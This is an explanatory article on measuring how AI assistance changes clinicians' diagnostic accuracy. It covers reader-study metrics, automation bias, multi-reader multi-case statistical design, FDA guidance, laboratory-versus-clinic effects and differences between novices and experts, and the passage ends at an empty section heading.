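# How AI assistance changes the diagnostic accuracy of clinicians

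## What is measured when a doctor reads with AI

In AI-assisted diagnosis, a clinician interprets a patient's case with access to an AI system's output. Radiologists, endoscopists and pathologists use it with images, while other physicians use it with written case histories and, more recently, in conversation with a chatbot. The clinician usually makes the final decision, on the reasoning that doctor and software will catch some of each other's mistakes.

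In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) put 227 professional radiologists in roughly the following position (the percentages are invented). A radiologist is reading a chest X-ray with a white patch over part of one lung. The patch may be fluid, pus or blood. Software estimates from the X-ray that the chance of pneumonia is 70%. Before seeing that estimate, the radiologist would have said 40%. She also knows something the software didn't have access to: the patient has no cough, which makes pus less likely and cancer more likely.

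Studies need to test whether a doctor's answer becomes more accurate once she has seen the AI's estimate, whether that depends on how good she was to begin with, and what happens when the estimate is badly wrong. They also need to explain why doctors who see the AI's output often score below the same AI working alone.

### Scoring a reader

Researchers call the clinician who interprets the cases a reader, even when the cases are vignettes (written descriptions of patients). A reading is assisted if the reader can see the AI's output and unassisted otherwise. "AI alone" means the software's output on the same cases, with no clinician involved.

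To call any answer right or wrong, researchers need a reference standard. *Experimental evidence of effective human–AI collaboration in medical decision-making* (Reverberi, Rigon and colleagues, 2022), a study of colonoscopy, used the laboratory examination of tissue from each of 504 growths in the bowel. Agarwal and colleagues had no comparable standard, because most chest diseases have no definitive test and doctors order the tests that do exist selectively, depending on what the radiologist recommended. They instead asked five experienced chest radiologists to estimate the probability of disease for every patient, and counted a disease as present when the average was above 50%. Accuracy in that experiment therefore means agreement with the panel, so a reader who correctly spotted something that all five had missed would be scored as less accurate.

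Accuracy is the share of cases a reader gets right. It doesn't distinguish missed disease from false alarms, so most studies split it into sensitivity, the share of diseased cases the reader calls positive, and specificity, the share of healthy cases the reader calls negative. The percentages in *Malignant cerebral edema after endovascular thrombectomy*, a study of dangerous brain swelling after clot removal, correspond to 22 patients with the swelling and 64 without. Senior neuroradiologists working unassisted missed 8 of the 22 (a sensitivity of 14/22, or 63.6%) and raised 14 false alarms among the 64 (a specificity of 50/64, or 78.1%). With AI, they missed 7 and raised 10 false alarms, so sensitivity was 68.2% and specificity 84.4%. Their accuracy rose from 74.4% to 80.2%, but the improvement in sensitivity reflects only one more patient correctly identified.

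Two readers can have similar accuracy but make different kinds of errors. In *Cooperation between artificial intelligence and endoscopists for diagnosing invasion depth*, which concerns early stomach cancer, the AI was right on 72.5% of test images and the endoscopists on 70.0%. The endoscopists missed almost half of the positive cases (sensitivity of 52%, against 74% for the AI) but had fewer false positives (specificity of 88%, against 71%).

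Sensitivity and specificity also depend on where a reader draws the line between "probably healthy" and "probably ill". A reader who calls every case positive has perfect sensitivity and zero specificity. The ROC curve accounts for this by plotting sensitivity against the false-alarm rate (one minus specificity) for every possible line. In an invented example, a reader rates her suspicion of disease out of 100 for five patients, giving the two diseased ones 80 and 40 and the three healthy ones 60, 30 and 10. With the line at 70, she catches one of the two diseased patients and raises no false alarms. With the line at 35, she catches both but raises a false alarm for one of the three healthy patients.

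The area under that curve, the AUC, is the chance that a diseased case gets a higher rating than a healthy one. These patients form six pairs of one diseased and one healthy patient. The diseased patient has the higher rating in five of them (the exception is 40 against 60), so the AUC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. A reader with a good AUC can still make poor decisions by setting the cutoff for diagnosing disease too high or too low.

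### Better than what

A claim that AI "improved accuracy" usually means that doctors were more accurate with AI than without it. They may still have been less accurate than the AI alone. In *Ultrasound-based deep learning radiomics for enhanced axillary lymph node metastasis assessment*, radiologists judged whether cancer had reached the lymph nodes of the armpit. With the model's help, a junior radiologist's AUC rose from 0.71 to 0.82 and a senior's from 0.75 to 0.85. The model alone scored 0.95, so both radiologists would have done better by copying its answers.

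AI assistance can bring no measurable improvement in physicians' diagnostic reasoning even when the model alone scores much higher than physicians using it. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes a randomised trial in which physicians with access to GPT-4, a large language model (an AI system that generates text), scored 76% on diagnostic reasoning. Physicians without it scored 74%, and the model alone scored 92%.

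The strictest comparison is between assisted doctors and whichever was more accurate alone, the doctors or the AI. If unassisted doctors score 77% and the AI scores 73%, assisted doctors who score 75% beat the AI but do worse than doctors without it. Many studies don't report enough to make this comparison. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a scoping review, found 67 diagnostic studies that compared clinicians with and without AI, and only 36 of them also reported how the AI did on its own.

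The scores being compared also have to come from the same cases. *Artificial intelligence for fracture detection on computed tomography*, a meta-analysis, gives pooled sensitivities of 0.89 for AI alone, 0.83 for unaided readers and 0.88 for aided readers. But only three studies supplied the figure for aided readers, while far more supplied the one for AI alone. The 0.01 difference between those two figures therefore comes from different sets of patients and is very weak evidence about which is better.

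### Where a gain or a loss comes from

Comparing the doctor's own answer with the AI's places every case in one of four situations. The numbers in this table are invented.

| Situation | Cases out of 100 | If the doctor adopts the AI's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 75 | Nothing changes |
| Only the AI right | 15 | She corrects an error |
| Only the doctor right | 5 | She loses a correct answer |
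| Neither right | 5 | She is still wrong |

Suppose a doctor and an AI are both right on 75 cases, only the doctor is right on 5, and only the AI is right on 15. Alone, the doctor gets 80 cases right and the AI gets 90. If she adopts the AI's answer in 40% of the cases where only the AI is right, and in 20% of those where only she is right, she gains 6 correct answers and loses 1. Her score rises to 85, which is still below the AI's 90.

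In this example, the doctor scores 80 alone and the AI scores 90. Adopting all of the AI's useful corrections would add 15 points to her score, and adopting all of its harmful ones would subtract 5. If she adopts a share *p* of the useful corrections and a share *q* of the harmful ones, her score is 80 + 15*p* − 5*q*. If *q* is 20%, she beats the AI only by adopting more than 73% of the useful corrections. If she cannot tell good advice from bad, *p* and *q* are equal and her score is 80 + 10*p*, which stays between her unaided score and the AI's however much she trusts it. To score above 90, she has to tell useful corrections from harmful ones, and doing so perfectly would raise her score to 95.

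Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, prove the general version. Assume that the AI alone is more accurate than the doctor alone, and that she never abandons an answer they share. Then the doctor with AI is more accurate than either alone if and only if her overrides of the AI are right more often than they are wrong. In the invented example she correctly overrides the AI on 4 cases, so to beat both she must wrongly override it on at most 3 of the other 15.

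They also published counts from seven clinical datasets. The adoption rates below come from dividing those counts.

| Task | Doctor alone | AI alone | Assisted | Useful corrections adopted | Harmful ones adopted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knee MRI | 0.76 | 0.80 | 0.77 | 16% | 9% |
| ECG | 0.59 | 0.70 | 0.66 | 41% | 14% |
| Spine X-ray | 0.79 | 0.78 | 0.88 | 81% | 10% |
| Endoscopy, bleeding risk | 0.73 | 0.83 | 0.78 | 37% | 15% |
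| Endoscopy, inflammation | 0.78 | 0.81 | 0.80 | 34% | 15% |
| Endoscopy, ulcerative colitis | 0.83 | 0.80 | 0.84 | 34% | 22% |
| Endoscopy, colorectal growths | 0.77 | 0.73 | 0.80 | 77% | 36% |

Assisted doctors beat both baselines in three datasets, and in all three the doctors had started at least slightly ahead of the AI. Campagner and colleagues describe the other four as a "dominance trap", in which a strong AI makes doctors less willing to intervene. The counts do not fit that description very well, because doctors in those four datasets intervened often, though mostly when the AI was right. They followed wrong output in only 9% to 15% of their chances to do so, and rejected correct output in 59% to 84%.

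The table calls for some caution because researchers simulated the AI in five of the datasets, and the two with a real system (spine and colorectal) are also the two with high adoption of useful corrections. The colorectal row draws on the experiment by Reverberi and colleagues, where the AI could also fail to give a clear diagnosis. They scored the AI once without these unclear outputs and once counting them as errors. The row covers nearly every reading in the experiment, which suggests that it counts unclear outputs as errors, and this makes the AI easier to beat.

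Cases where doctor and AI agree can also shift the total, though usually not by much. Readers sometimes change their minds on a second look at an image, even without help. Where there are more than two possible answers, a wrong suggestion can also prompt a third answer that is correct. In *AI, Take the Wheel*, Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026) saw this outside medicine, when quiz teams with AI teammates reached the right answer in 5.5% of the cases where neither side had it at first.

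### Automation bias, automation neglect and complementarity

Automation bias means giving AI output too much weight, so the doctor follows it when it is wrong. The resulting errors fall in the row of the invented table where only the doctor was right. Automation neglect means giving the output too little weight, so the doctor discounts it when it is correct. Those errors fall in the row where only the AI was right. Many papers instead use the terms over-reliance and under-reliance, which *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) defines as accepting incorrect advice and rejecting correct advice.

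Following a wrong answer from the AI does not prove bias. The invented doctor and her AI disagree on 20 cases, and the AI is right on 15 of them. If she cannot tell which 15, her best policy is to follow the AI every time. She then makes five errors, even though she gave the AI no more weight than its record justified. Agarwal and colleagues therefore use a formal model of belief updating to define both terms by the relative weight a reader gives to the AI's information and to her own, rather than by counting errors.

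Counting is easier, and most experiments do it. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) had 28 pathology experts estimate the percentage of tumour cells in images, first alone and then, two weeks later, with AI. They defined automation bias as abandoning a correct first judgement for wrong AI advice, and put the rate at about 7%. Comparing such rates requires knowing their denominators. The invented doctor loses one correct answer, which is 1% of all her cases but 20% of the cases in which the AI could have misled her.

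Software can also mislead a reader by failing to mark a lesion. Psychologists call it an omission error when the reader then misses a lesion she would otherwise have caught, and a commission error when she acts on wrong output.

When answers are numbers, a finer measure is the weight of advice, which is the distance the reader moved from her first estimate divided by the distance between that estimate and the AI's. A pathologist who starts at 40% tumour cells, sees 60% from the AI and settles on 50% has a weight of 0.5. Rosbach and colleagues cite an average of about 0.3 in general research on advice, and 0.54 among general practitioners who assessed cancer risk with AI. The weight doesn't show whether readers should have moved that far, because that depends on how good the advice was.

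Complementarity is the case in which the assisted doctor is more accurate than both the unassisted doctor and the AI alone. *Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) treats it as a yes-or-no property, which misses any improvement that doesn't surpass the AI. The hypothetical doctor who went from 80 to 85 fails the test, although five more patients in a hundred got the right diagnosis. A study can also easily leave the question undecided. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, assisted physicians did slightly better than the AI alone, with an odds ratio of 1.24, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 0.45 to 3.44. The result is therefore compatible with complementarity, but also with assisted physicians doing clearly worse than the AI alone.

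### What the doctor sees, and when

The simplest form of AI output is a mark on the image. In the study by Reverberi and colleagues, endoscopists saw a green box around each growth. In the second session they also saw a label that could change from one video frame to the next between "adenoma" (a growth that can turn into cancer), "non-adenoma", "no prediction" and "analyzing", so they had to form their own impression of what the AI had concluded. The radiologists in the X-ray experiment saw a probability for each disease. Other systems offer a ranked list of possible diagnoses or a draft report, such as those that software wrote from CT scans in *AI-assisted radiologists vs. standard double reading for rib fracture detection*. With language models, the clinician can also have a conversation. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* describes a more unusual system, which turns about an hour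 of a newborn's brain recording into about five seconds of sound for a clinician to listen to.

The meaning of "AI alone" depends on the form of the AI's output. A probability needs a cut-off before it can be scored as right or wrong, and a ranked list needs a rule about whether a correct diagnosis in third place counts. In a conversation, the output depends on what the doctor types, so the model's solo score comes from someone else's prompt and may be based on answers that the doctors in the study never saw.

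The timing of the AI output also matters. Some studies show it from the start, and others only after the reader has committed to a first opinion. Recording a first opinion lets researchers sort each case into one of the four situations and see which answers changed. It also lets them set aside cases in which the final answer matches both the first opinion and the AI. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) points out that these cases reveal nothing about reliance, because the reader may have relied on the AI or simply agreed with it. The drawback is that the assisted answer then always comes from a second look at the case, which may account for part of the gain.

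When doctors see the AI's output from the start, researchers have to infer what they would have said without it. They can use other doctors' readings, or the same doctor's unassisted reading of the case after a washout, an interval of weeks meant to let the memory fade. Agarwal and colleagues ran versions of their experiment both ways. When the same doctor reads a case on two separate occasions, some of the answers that the AI seems to have overturned would have changed anyway.

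## How multi-reader multi-case studies are designed and analysed

In a multi-reader multi-case (MRMC) study, several readers interpret a shared set of cases. Researchers usually want to know whether AI would help doctors in general with patients in general, but a different sample of doctors or patients would have given a somewhat different result. The analysis therefore accounts for chance in the selection of both readers and cases.

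### Why researchers can't simply pool the readings

*Development and Crossover Evaluation of an Artificial Intelligence‐Assisted System* (Fujisawa, Kuwahara and colleagues, 2026) tested software that marks suspected tumours on ultrasound images of the pancreas. Five novices each read 120 short image sequences that showed a lesion, for a total of 600 readings. Without AI, they found the lesion in 76.8% of these readings, with a reported 95% confidence interval of 73.5% to 80.2%. If the 600 readings were independent, the interval would be almost exactly the same.

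The readings were related, because all five novices looked at the same 120 sequences and all five can miss a lesion that is hard to see. Suppose any two novices' results on the same sequence have a correlation of 0.5 (an invented figure). The 600 readings then carry as much information as 200 unrelated ones, and the margin of error grows from 3.4 to 5.8 percentage points. The larger margin still does not account for the chance that five other novices would have done better or worse.

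Pooling different readers' ratings can also bias the AUC itself downward, as Gallas, Chen and colleagues warn in *Impact of Prevalence and Case Distribution in Lab-based Diagnostic Imaging Studies*. One reader's 60 out of 100 may mean the same level of suspicion as another's 30. A pooled ranking can therefore place the first reader's healthy cases above the second reader's diseased ones, even if each reader ranked her own cases perfectly.

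### Who reads what, and in which order

Much of the standard advice on design comes from *Clinical Performance Assessment* (2022), the US Food and Drug Administration's guidance for manufacturers on testing software that marks possible abnormalities on radiology images. Its default is a fully crossed study, where every reader reads every case both with and without AI. This gives the most statistical power for a given number of cases, but it takes a lot of the readers' time. In *Impact of AI on Breast Cancer Detection Rates in Mammography by Radiologists* (Goh, Du and colleagues, 2025), 17 radiologists each read 500 mammograms twice, for a total of 17,000 readings.

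A split-plot study reduces that load. In one version, researchers divide readers and cases into groups, and each group of readers reads only its own group of cases. Each reader does less work, but the study needs more patients with a confirmed diagnosis. In another version, different readers work with and without AI. No reader then sees a case twice, but differences in skill between the two groups add noise. Hillis and Schartz (2018), in *Multireader sample size program for diagnostic studies*, calculated how many readings a comparison of two types of MRI scan would need. Eight readers who used both types would need 2,144 readings in total, while separate groups of ten readers would need 2,700 for the same statistical power.

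If the same doctors read with and without AI, they can do so in one sitting or two. In a sequential design, which takes one sitting, the reader gives an unassisted answer, then immediately sees the AI's output and may revise. This suits software that doctors will use as a second opinion, and it removes day-to-day variation in a reader's judgement. The FDA is concerned that looking at the case again may itself affect the answer, and that readers may try less hard on the unassisted answer because they know help is coming. To encourage full effort, it suggests stopping at the unassisted answer for a random share of cases and telling readers which ones only after they have answered.

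In a crossover design, each reader sees half the cases with AI and half without in the first session, and the reverse in the second. Anything that makes one session better than the other, such as practice or fatigue, cancels out in the comparison. The drawback is more random variation between the two readings. If researchers select the readers with the worst unassisted scores, some of their later improvement will be due to chance.

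FDA recommends a washout of at least four weeks between sessions and asks manufacturers to justify a different gap with data. In the study by Gallas and colleagues, the gap was at least 27 days, with a median of 49.5. FDA also recommends randomising readers, cases and reading conditions. Goh and colleagues shuffled the mammograms for the second reading, but all 17 radiologists read without AI first, over six weeks, and then with AI after a month's break. Thirteen of them were still in training, so anything they learned in the meantime counts as a benefit of the software. Fujisawa and colleagues avoided this by randomising which half of the images each reader saw first with AI.

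### Which cases, and what counts as a right answer

Disease is rare in screening, so a study with an ordinary mix of patients must be very large. The Digital Mammographic Imaging Screening Trial (DMIST), which compared digital mammograms with film, enrolled 49,528 women. Among the 19,897 with dense breasts, there were 165 cancers, or about one in 120. Most reader studies therefore enrich the sample with diseased cases. Goh and colleagues used 250 women with cancer and 250 without.

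The FDA accepts enrichment and stress testing, its term for adding unusually difficult cases. It advises against choosing cases based on how well the software did on them. An enriched study cannot directly estimate how often a positive reading is correct, because that depends on how common the disease is. A stress test can also exaggerate the average benefit if the software helps most with difficult cases.

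The reference standard can be harder to establish for healthy patients than for diseased ones. A biopsy can confirm a cancer, but doctors don't normally biopsy a breast that looks healthy. Goh and colleagues therefore counted a case as normal only if the patient went 24 months without a cancer diagnosis. Excluding patients without a confirmed diagnosis creates a bias, because doctors are more likely to investigate patients who look suspicious. Where experts set the standard, the FDA wants manufacturers to explain how they combined conflicting opinions, and says that those experts should not also serve as readers.

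FDA recommends a summary of the ROC curve, usually the AUC, as the primary endpoint, with sensitivity and specificity as secondary results. Sensitivity and specificity reflect where the reader sets her cutoff, which the AUC does not. Gallas and colleagues collected data for both in the same reading. They asked each radiologist whether she would recall the patient for more tests, then asked for a score on one 101-point scale if she would and on another if she would not. Together the two scales formed a 202-point ranking, with every patient she would recall above every patient she would not.

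None of these measures depends on whether the reader found the right spot. A radiologist who marks harmless tissue in the left breast and misses a cancer in the right one is still credited with a true positive. Studies of localisation often use the free-response ROC curve, which plots the share of lesions found against the average number of false marks per case. One summary of such data is the chance that a lesion gets a higher rating than anything the reader marked on a normal case. *Effect of reconstruction methods and x-ray tube current–time product on nodule detection* uses this measure for lung nodules in a dummy chest.

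Researchers also have to decide how closely a reader's mark must match the experts' mark. Fujisawa and colleagues divided the area shared by the reader's box and the experts' box by the total area the two boxes covered, and counted a lesion as found if this ratio was at least 0.30 in two consecutive frames. They chose a low threshold because the software is meant to draw attention to a region, which doesn't require an exact outline.

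### The Obuchowski–Rockette analysis

The most common analyses of MRMC studies go back to Obuchowski and Rockette and to Dorfman, Berbaum and Metz. Hillis and Schartz set out the Obuchowski–Rockette model in its current form. It starts from one accuracy score, usually an AUC, for each reader under each condition. If *i* is the condition (unassisted or assisted) and *j* is the reader, the score is:

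θ̂ᵢⱼ = μ + τᵢ + Rⱼ + (τR)ᵢⱼ + εᵢⱼ

- μ is the overall average.
- τᵢ is the effect of the condition, so the average benefit of AI is τ for assisted reading minus τ for unassisted reading.
- Rⱼ is how much better or worse reader *j* is in general.
- (τR)ᵢⱼ lets some readers benefit more than others.
- εᵢⱼ is error, which comes from the particular cases in the study and from the reader's own inconsistency.

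The readers' errors are correlated because they share cases, whereas an ordinary analysis of variance assumes independent errors. The model includes three covariances to account for this. Cov₁ is the covariance between the same reader's errors under different conditions, Cov₂ is between different readers' errors under the same condition, and Cov₃ is between different readers' errors under different conditions. Researchers can estimate them with the jackknife, by leaving out one case at a time and recalculating every AUC.

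The test for a difference between the conditions uses this statistic, where *r* is the number of readers:

F = MS(T) / [MS(T×R) + *r* × max(Cov₂ − Cov₃, 0)]

MS(T) measures the difference between the two conditions, and MS(T×R) measures how much that difference varies from reader to reader. Researchers compare F with an F distribution that has 1 and df₂ degrees of freedom, where:

df₂ = (*r* − 1) × {[MS(T×R) + *r* × max(Cov₂ − Cov₃, 0)] / MS(T×R)}²

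With two conditions, the statistic has a simpler form. Let *d* be the average difference between a reader's assisted and unassisted scores, and *s*² the variance of that difference across readers. If Cov₂ is at least as large as Cov₃, then:

F = *d*² / [*s*²/*r* + 2(Cov₂ − Cov₃)]

Without the covariance term, this is the square of the t statistic from an ordinary paired t-test on the readers' scores. That test would be enough if the researchers cared only about the cases in their study. The covariance term accounts for how the result might change with a different sample of cases. It is large when certain cases raise or lower the benefit for all readers together, which is plausible with AI because all readers see the same output. For example, if the software happens to be right about the hardest cases in the sample, all the readers benefit.

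### Why more readers stop helping

Hillis and Schartz illustrate the method with a study in which five radiologists used two types of MRI scan to look for a tear in the aorta in 114 patients. The average AUCs were 0.941 and 0.897, a difference of 0.044. Cov₂ − Cov₃ was about 0.000105, and the published confidence interval implies that *s*² was about 0.0011. The denominator of F is then 0.0011/5 + 2 × 0.000105, or about 0.00043, which gives an F of about 4.5. The published *p* value is 0.0517.

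The same figures can be used to estimate the standard error with more radiologists of the same kind. The standard error is the square root of the denominator. The last column shows the standard error that results from wrongly treating all the AUCs as independent.

| Readers | Part that shrinks with more readers | Part that doesn't | Standard error | If all scores were independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
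| 5 | 0.00022 | 0.00021 | 0.021 | 0.018 |
| 10 | 0.00011 | 0.00021 | 0.018 | 0.013 |
| 20 | 0.00006 | 0.00021 | 0.016 | 0.009 |
| Unlimited | 0 | 0.00021 | 0.014 | 0 |

Going from five readers to twenty reduces the standard error by less than a quarter, to about 0.016, and adding readers alone cannot bring it below 0.014. Keeping five readers and doubling the number of patients to 228 would also bring it to about 0.016, with half as many readings in total as the twenty-reader design.

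The error from assuming independence also grows as a study adds readers, who are easier to recruit than patients. With five readers, the standard error calculated this way is only slightly too small, because each radiologist used both types of scan and this pairing removes some of the noise. With twenty readers, it is a little over half of what it should be.

Too few readers cause the opposite problem. Hillis and Schartz calculate that, to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.05, a similar study would need 134 patients with eight readers, 170 with six and 213 with five. With three readers, even 2,000 patients wouldn't be enough, because extra patients don't average out real differences between readers. Researchers who want a conclusion only about their own five readers would need 126 patients. Hillis and Schartz recommend at least four readers for any claim about readers in general,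 and complain that papers often don't state which population their conclusions apply to.

### Related methods, and studies that mix them

The Dorfman–Berbaum–Metz method turns each reader's AUC into one value per case, using the change in the AUC when that case is left out, and runs an analysis of variance on those values. For a fully crossed study, it gives the same result as the Obuchowski–Rockette method with jackknife covariances. Obuchowski–Rockette is more general because it accepts other covariance estimates and covers split-plot designs.

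Gallas developed a different method, available in the FDA's iMRMC software. An AUC is an average over pairs of one diseased and one healthy case, so its variance depends on the covariances between results for pairs that share a reader or a case. The method estimates these covariances directly, without the Obuchowski–Rockette model of reader and error terms. It divides the difference in AUC by its standard error and compares the result with a t distribution. Gallas and colleagues used it for split-plot studies of mammography.

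Statisticians check methods for analysing multi-reader studies on simulated ratings, where the right answer is known. In *Roe and Metz identical-test simulation model for validating multi-reader methods of analysis*, Hillis (2023) points out that earlier simulations of "no difference" gave the two tests equal average AUCs but let them differ in other ways. The paper shows how to simulate two tests that are identical in every respect.

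Published AI studies don't always apply these methods to the result they emphasise. Goh and colleagues used Obuchowski–Rockette for the AUC but permutation tests for sensitivity. Senior residents' sensitivity improved significantly with AI, but the improvement in their AUC was not significant (*p* = 0.13). Fujisawa and colleagues used a chi-squared test for their main result, a rise in novices' sensitivity. This test doesn't account for the shared images or the small number of novices, of whom there were only five. All five improved, so the direction of the effect is more convincing than the reported *p* value. *Artificial intelligence–assisted breast ultrasound* is more consistent, using Obuchowski–Rockette for the AUC and mixed models for sensitivity and specificity.

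### What the FDA asks for

The FDA's current guidance, which its website lists as final, dates from 28 September 2022 and replaced a version from January 2020. Its recommendations are not binding, although a separate regulation requires makers of some image-analysis software to show that their products improve readers' performance. The guidance covers software that detects possible abnormalities, including the detection part of combined products. It excludes software that only helps doctors diagnose a finding or decide which patient to see first, so it does not apply to many AI systems used in diagnosis.

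The FDA wants manufacturers to fix the hypotheses, endpoints, scoring rules and criteria for success before the study begins, and to justify the numbers of readers and cases. The readers should resemble the doctors who will use the product, and should practise with the software and rating scale on cases that don't appear in the test. Confidence intervals should account for variation between readers and between cases, and for uncertainty in the reference standard where that matters.

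Under the guidance, test cases must also be independent of those the developers used to build the software, and FDA discourages reusing them after retraining. A manufacturer that wants to reuse some should draw them at random from a growing collection, limit how often each can appear, recruit new readers each time and give the developers only summary results. Without these precautions, the software could gradually become tuned to the test cases.

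The usual control is a doctor reading without the software. FDA also mentions two doctors reading together, or an older product of the same type, as controls. It doesn't list the software alone, so a product can meet FDA's recommendations even if doctors using it are less accurate than the software by itself.

### Whether laboratory results carry over to the clinic

Reader studies take place under artificial conditions. These conditions are the same with and without AI, so any harm they do to accuracy should cancel out when the two are compared, as long as they affect assisted and unassisted reading equally.

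Gur and colleagues tested whether radiologists perform as well in the laboratory as in the clinic in *The "laboratory" effect* (2008). Nine experienced radiologists reread mammograms they had previously read in the clinic, mixed with others that were new to them. They had performed significantly better in the clinic (*p* = 0.035) and had differed less from one another. If doctors make more mistakes than usual in the laboratory, AI has more mistakes to correct, and its benefit will look larger than it would be in the clinic. The greater spread between readers could also make a real benefit harder to detect.

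Where radiologists read test images doesn't seem to affect how well they perform. *Radiologist Self-training* compared 335 Australian radiologists who read sets of test mammograms at workshops or at their own workplace, and found no significant difference in performance. But both groups knew they were being tested, so the comparison can't show how they would have read the same images in their routine work.

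In *If You Don’t Find It Often, You Often Don’t Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) slipped 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into the normal work of 14 radiologists over nine months. None of them reported noticing. Six of the radiologists later read all 100 mammograms in a laboratory session. The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers in the clinic and 12% in the laboratory. False alarms rose from 20% in the clinic to 27% in the laboratory, but the increase wasn't statistically significant.

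This is the opposite of Gur's result. If readers catch more cancers than usual when they know they are in a study, AI can add fewer, and the study will understate its effect on sensitivity. Evans and colleagues think the main cause was prevalence. About 1% of patients in the clinic had cancer during the experiment, compared with 50% in the laboratory, and people searching for something rare tend to stop sooner and dismiss ambiguous signs. Evans and colleagues doubt that motivation explains the gap, since the radiologists should have cared more when they believed the patients were real. But the setting and the prevalence changed together, so the experiment can't separate their effects.

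Gallas and colleagues varied the prevalence of cancer in five laboratory reader studies of mammograms from DMIST. With an ordinary mix of healthy women, raising the share of cancers from 11% to 46% increased sensitivity for digital mammograms from 0.68 to 0.75 and lowered specificity from 0.61 to 0.53, but hardly changed the AUC. This is the best argument for using the AUC in enriched studies. However, the AUC does change with the difficulty of the cases. When almost all the healthy women had mammograms that had raised suspicion in the original trial, the AUC for digital mammograms fell from 0.72 to 0.65 at about the same prevalence.

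These radiologists also worked without AI, and prevalence affects how much a reader should trust AI. In a hypothetical example, software flags 90% of diseased patients and 10% of healthy ones. If half the patients are ill, 90% of its flags are correct, but if 5 in 1,000 are ill, only about 4% are. A reader in an enriched study soon learns to take the flags seriously, while one in a screening clinic may learn to dismiss them. An enriched study could therefore overstate how often doctors will act on a correct flag, even if prevalence doesn't affect their unassisted AUC.

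The result can also be biased because no patient in a reader study has a biopsy after a false alarm, so readers can call anything doubtful positive. Some of the false alarms that AI removes might therefore never have happened in practice. Expert readers in the pancreas study had a specificity of only 55.6% without AI and 66.9% with it. Fujisawa and colleagues suggest that the experts were reading cautiously to avoid missing lesions, and that in practice they would look again from a different angle before deciding. Some of the 11-point gain may therefore come from the test format. An AUC endpoint helps here too, because it doesn't depend on how cautious the reader is.

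Readers often have less information than they would in practice. Gallas and colleagues showed their radiologists only the current mammograms, without the patient's history or earlier images. *Impact of Prior Mammograms on Radiologists and Radiographers' Detection* summarises previous research, which mostly found that earlier mammograms reduce false alarms but don't affect how many cancers radiologists find. Withholding them therefore leaves more false alarms for AI to correct, which inflates its benefit. But withholding the history makes it harder for the doctor to improve on the AI, because she loses information that the software doesn't have, such as the missing cough in the pneumonia example. Defenders would say that this design isolates the task of reading the image, which is a reasonable goal for testing a product but less so for predicting how accurate doctors will be with it.

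Time pressure is harder to assess. A reader without a queue of patients may catch things she would miss on a busy day, which leaves less for AI to add. She also has time to check the AI's suggestions, so she may reject more of the wrong ones than she would in practice. Goh and colleagues had an assistant time every reading, but timing readers doesn't put them under the pressure of a busy day.

Memory is probably a smaller problem. In a study where AI always comes second, remembering a case could inflate AI's measured benefit, whereas in a balanced crossover it would make the two readings more alike and hide part of a real difference. Evans and colleagues found nearly the same results after excluding cases that a radiologist had seen in both settings. The two parts of their experiment were at least nine months apart, much longer than a typical washout, so this result is only limited evidence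 that four weeks is long enough.

The most direct way to check a laboratory study is to see whether it finds the same difference as a trial in real patients. In women with dense breasts, the DMIST trial found an AUC of 0.78 for digital mammograms and 0.68 for film. Gallas and colleagues designed five laboratory studies to be large enough to detect a difference of that size, but none reproduced it. In the three studies with an ordinary mix of healthy women, the AUCs were about 0.71 for digital and 0.73 for film.

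This doesn't prove that the laboratory result was wrong. The original software for processing the digital images was no longer available, the monitors weren't calibrated, and radiologists in the trial could look at earlier mammograms. The trial's analysis also pooled ratings from different readers and ignored the variation between them, so the gap it found was less certain than it appeared. But the artificial setting did not preserve the difference between the two conditions, as it should have if the defenders of laboratory studies are right.

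## What reader studies find for novices and experts

Reader studies that report results by reader experience usually find that AI improves novices' accuracy more than experts'. This holds in several specialties, but the difference is often only a few percentage points. Many of the studies also have just one or two readers at each experience level.

### Skin lesions

The best-known early example is *Human–computer collaboration for skin cancer recognition* (2020), for which Tschandl, Rinner and colleagues turned diagnosis into a game to attract as many clinicians as possible. According to the trade publication HealthExec, 302 clinicians from 41 countries took part, including 169 board-certified dermatologists. They diagnosed images of pigmented skin lesions first without AI and then with it. Tschandl and colleagues found that the least experienced clinicians gained the most. They also found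 that clinicians assisted by good AI were more accurate than either clinicians or AI alone, a result called complementarity.

In *Human and artificial intelligence make a great team*, some readers saw a probability for each possible diagnosis, others saw a single probability that the lesion was malignant, and others saw a set of similar images. Only the list of probabilities improved accuracy. This may be because readers had to choose among several diagnoses, and a single probability of malignancy doesn't identify the correct one.

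Tschandl and colleagues also found that faulty AI misled clinicians at every level, including experts. Experiments with planted errors can test whether novices lose more accuracy than experts. In a press release that Medical Xpress published as *Study illustrates huge potential of human, artificial intelligence collaboration in medicine* (2020), the team concluded that developers should always test AI systems with their typical users, in addition to testing the software by itself.

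Newer dermatology studies show a similar pattern. *A multimodal vision foundation model for clinical dermatology* (2025) describes PanDerm, a system that also gives a probability for each diagnosis. In its reader study, 41 clinicians sorted skin lesions into seven classes, and their accuracy rose from 69% to 80% with AI. The gain was 17% for clinicians with low competence, 12% for those with medium competence and 6% for those with high competence. PanDerm alone scored 81%, so the assisted clinicians were on average no more accurate than the software.

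In *AI-augmented differential diagnosis of granulomatous rosacea and lupus miliaris disseminatus faciei*, a pilot study of two facial skin diseases that look alike, accuracy with AI assistance rose most among general practitioners, from 58.3% to 68.3%. It rose from 64.7% to 69.3% among dermatology residents and from 68.9% to 72.2% among dermatologists. But the test had 30 patients and only two general practitioners, who each diagnosed an average of three more patients correctly, compared with one more for the three dermatologists.

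Much of the evidence comes from small studies. *A systematic review and meta-analysis of artificial intelligence versus clinicians* found five studies in which clinicians used AI to classify magnified images of skin lesions as benign or malignant. Accuracy improved in all five, and more for less experienced clinicians, but the improvement was statistically significant in only two.

### Mammograms, fractures and the pancreas

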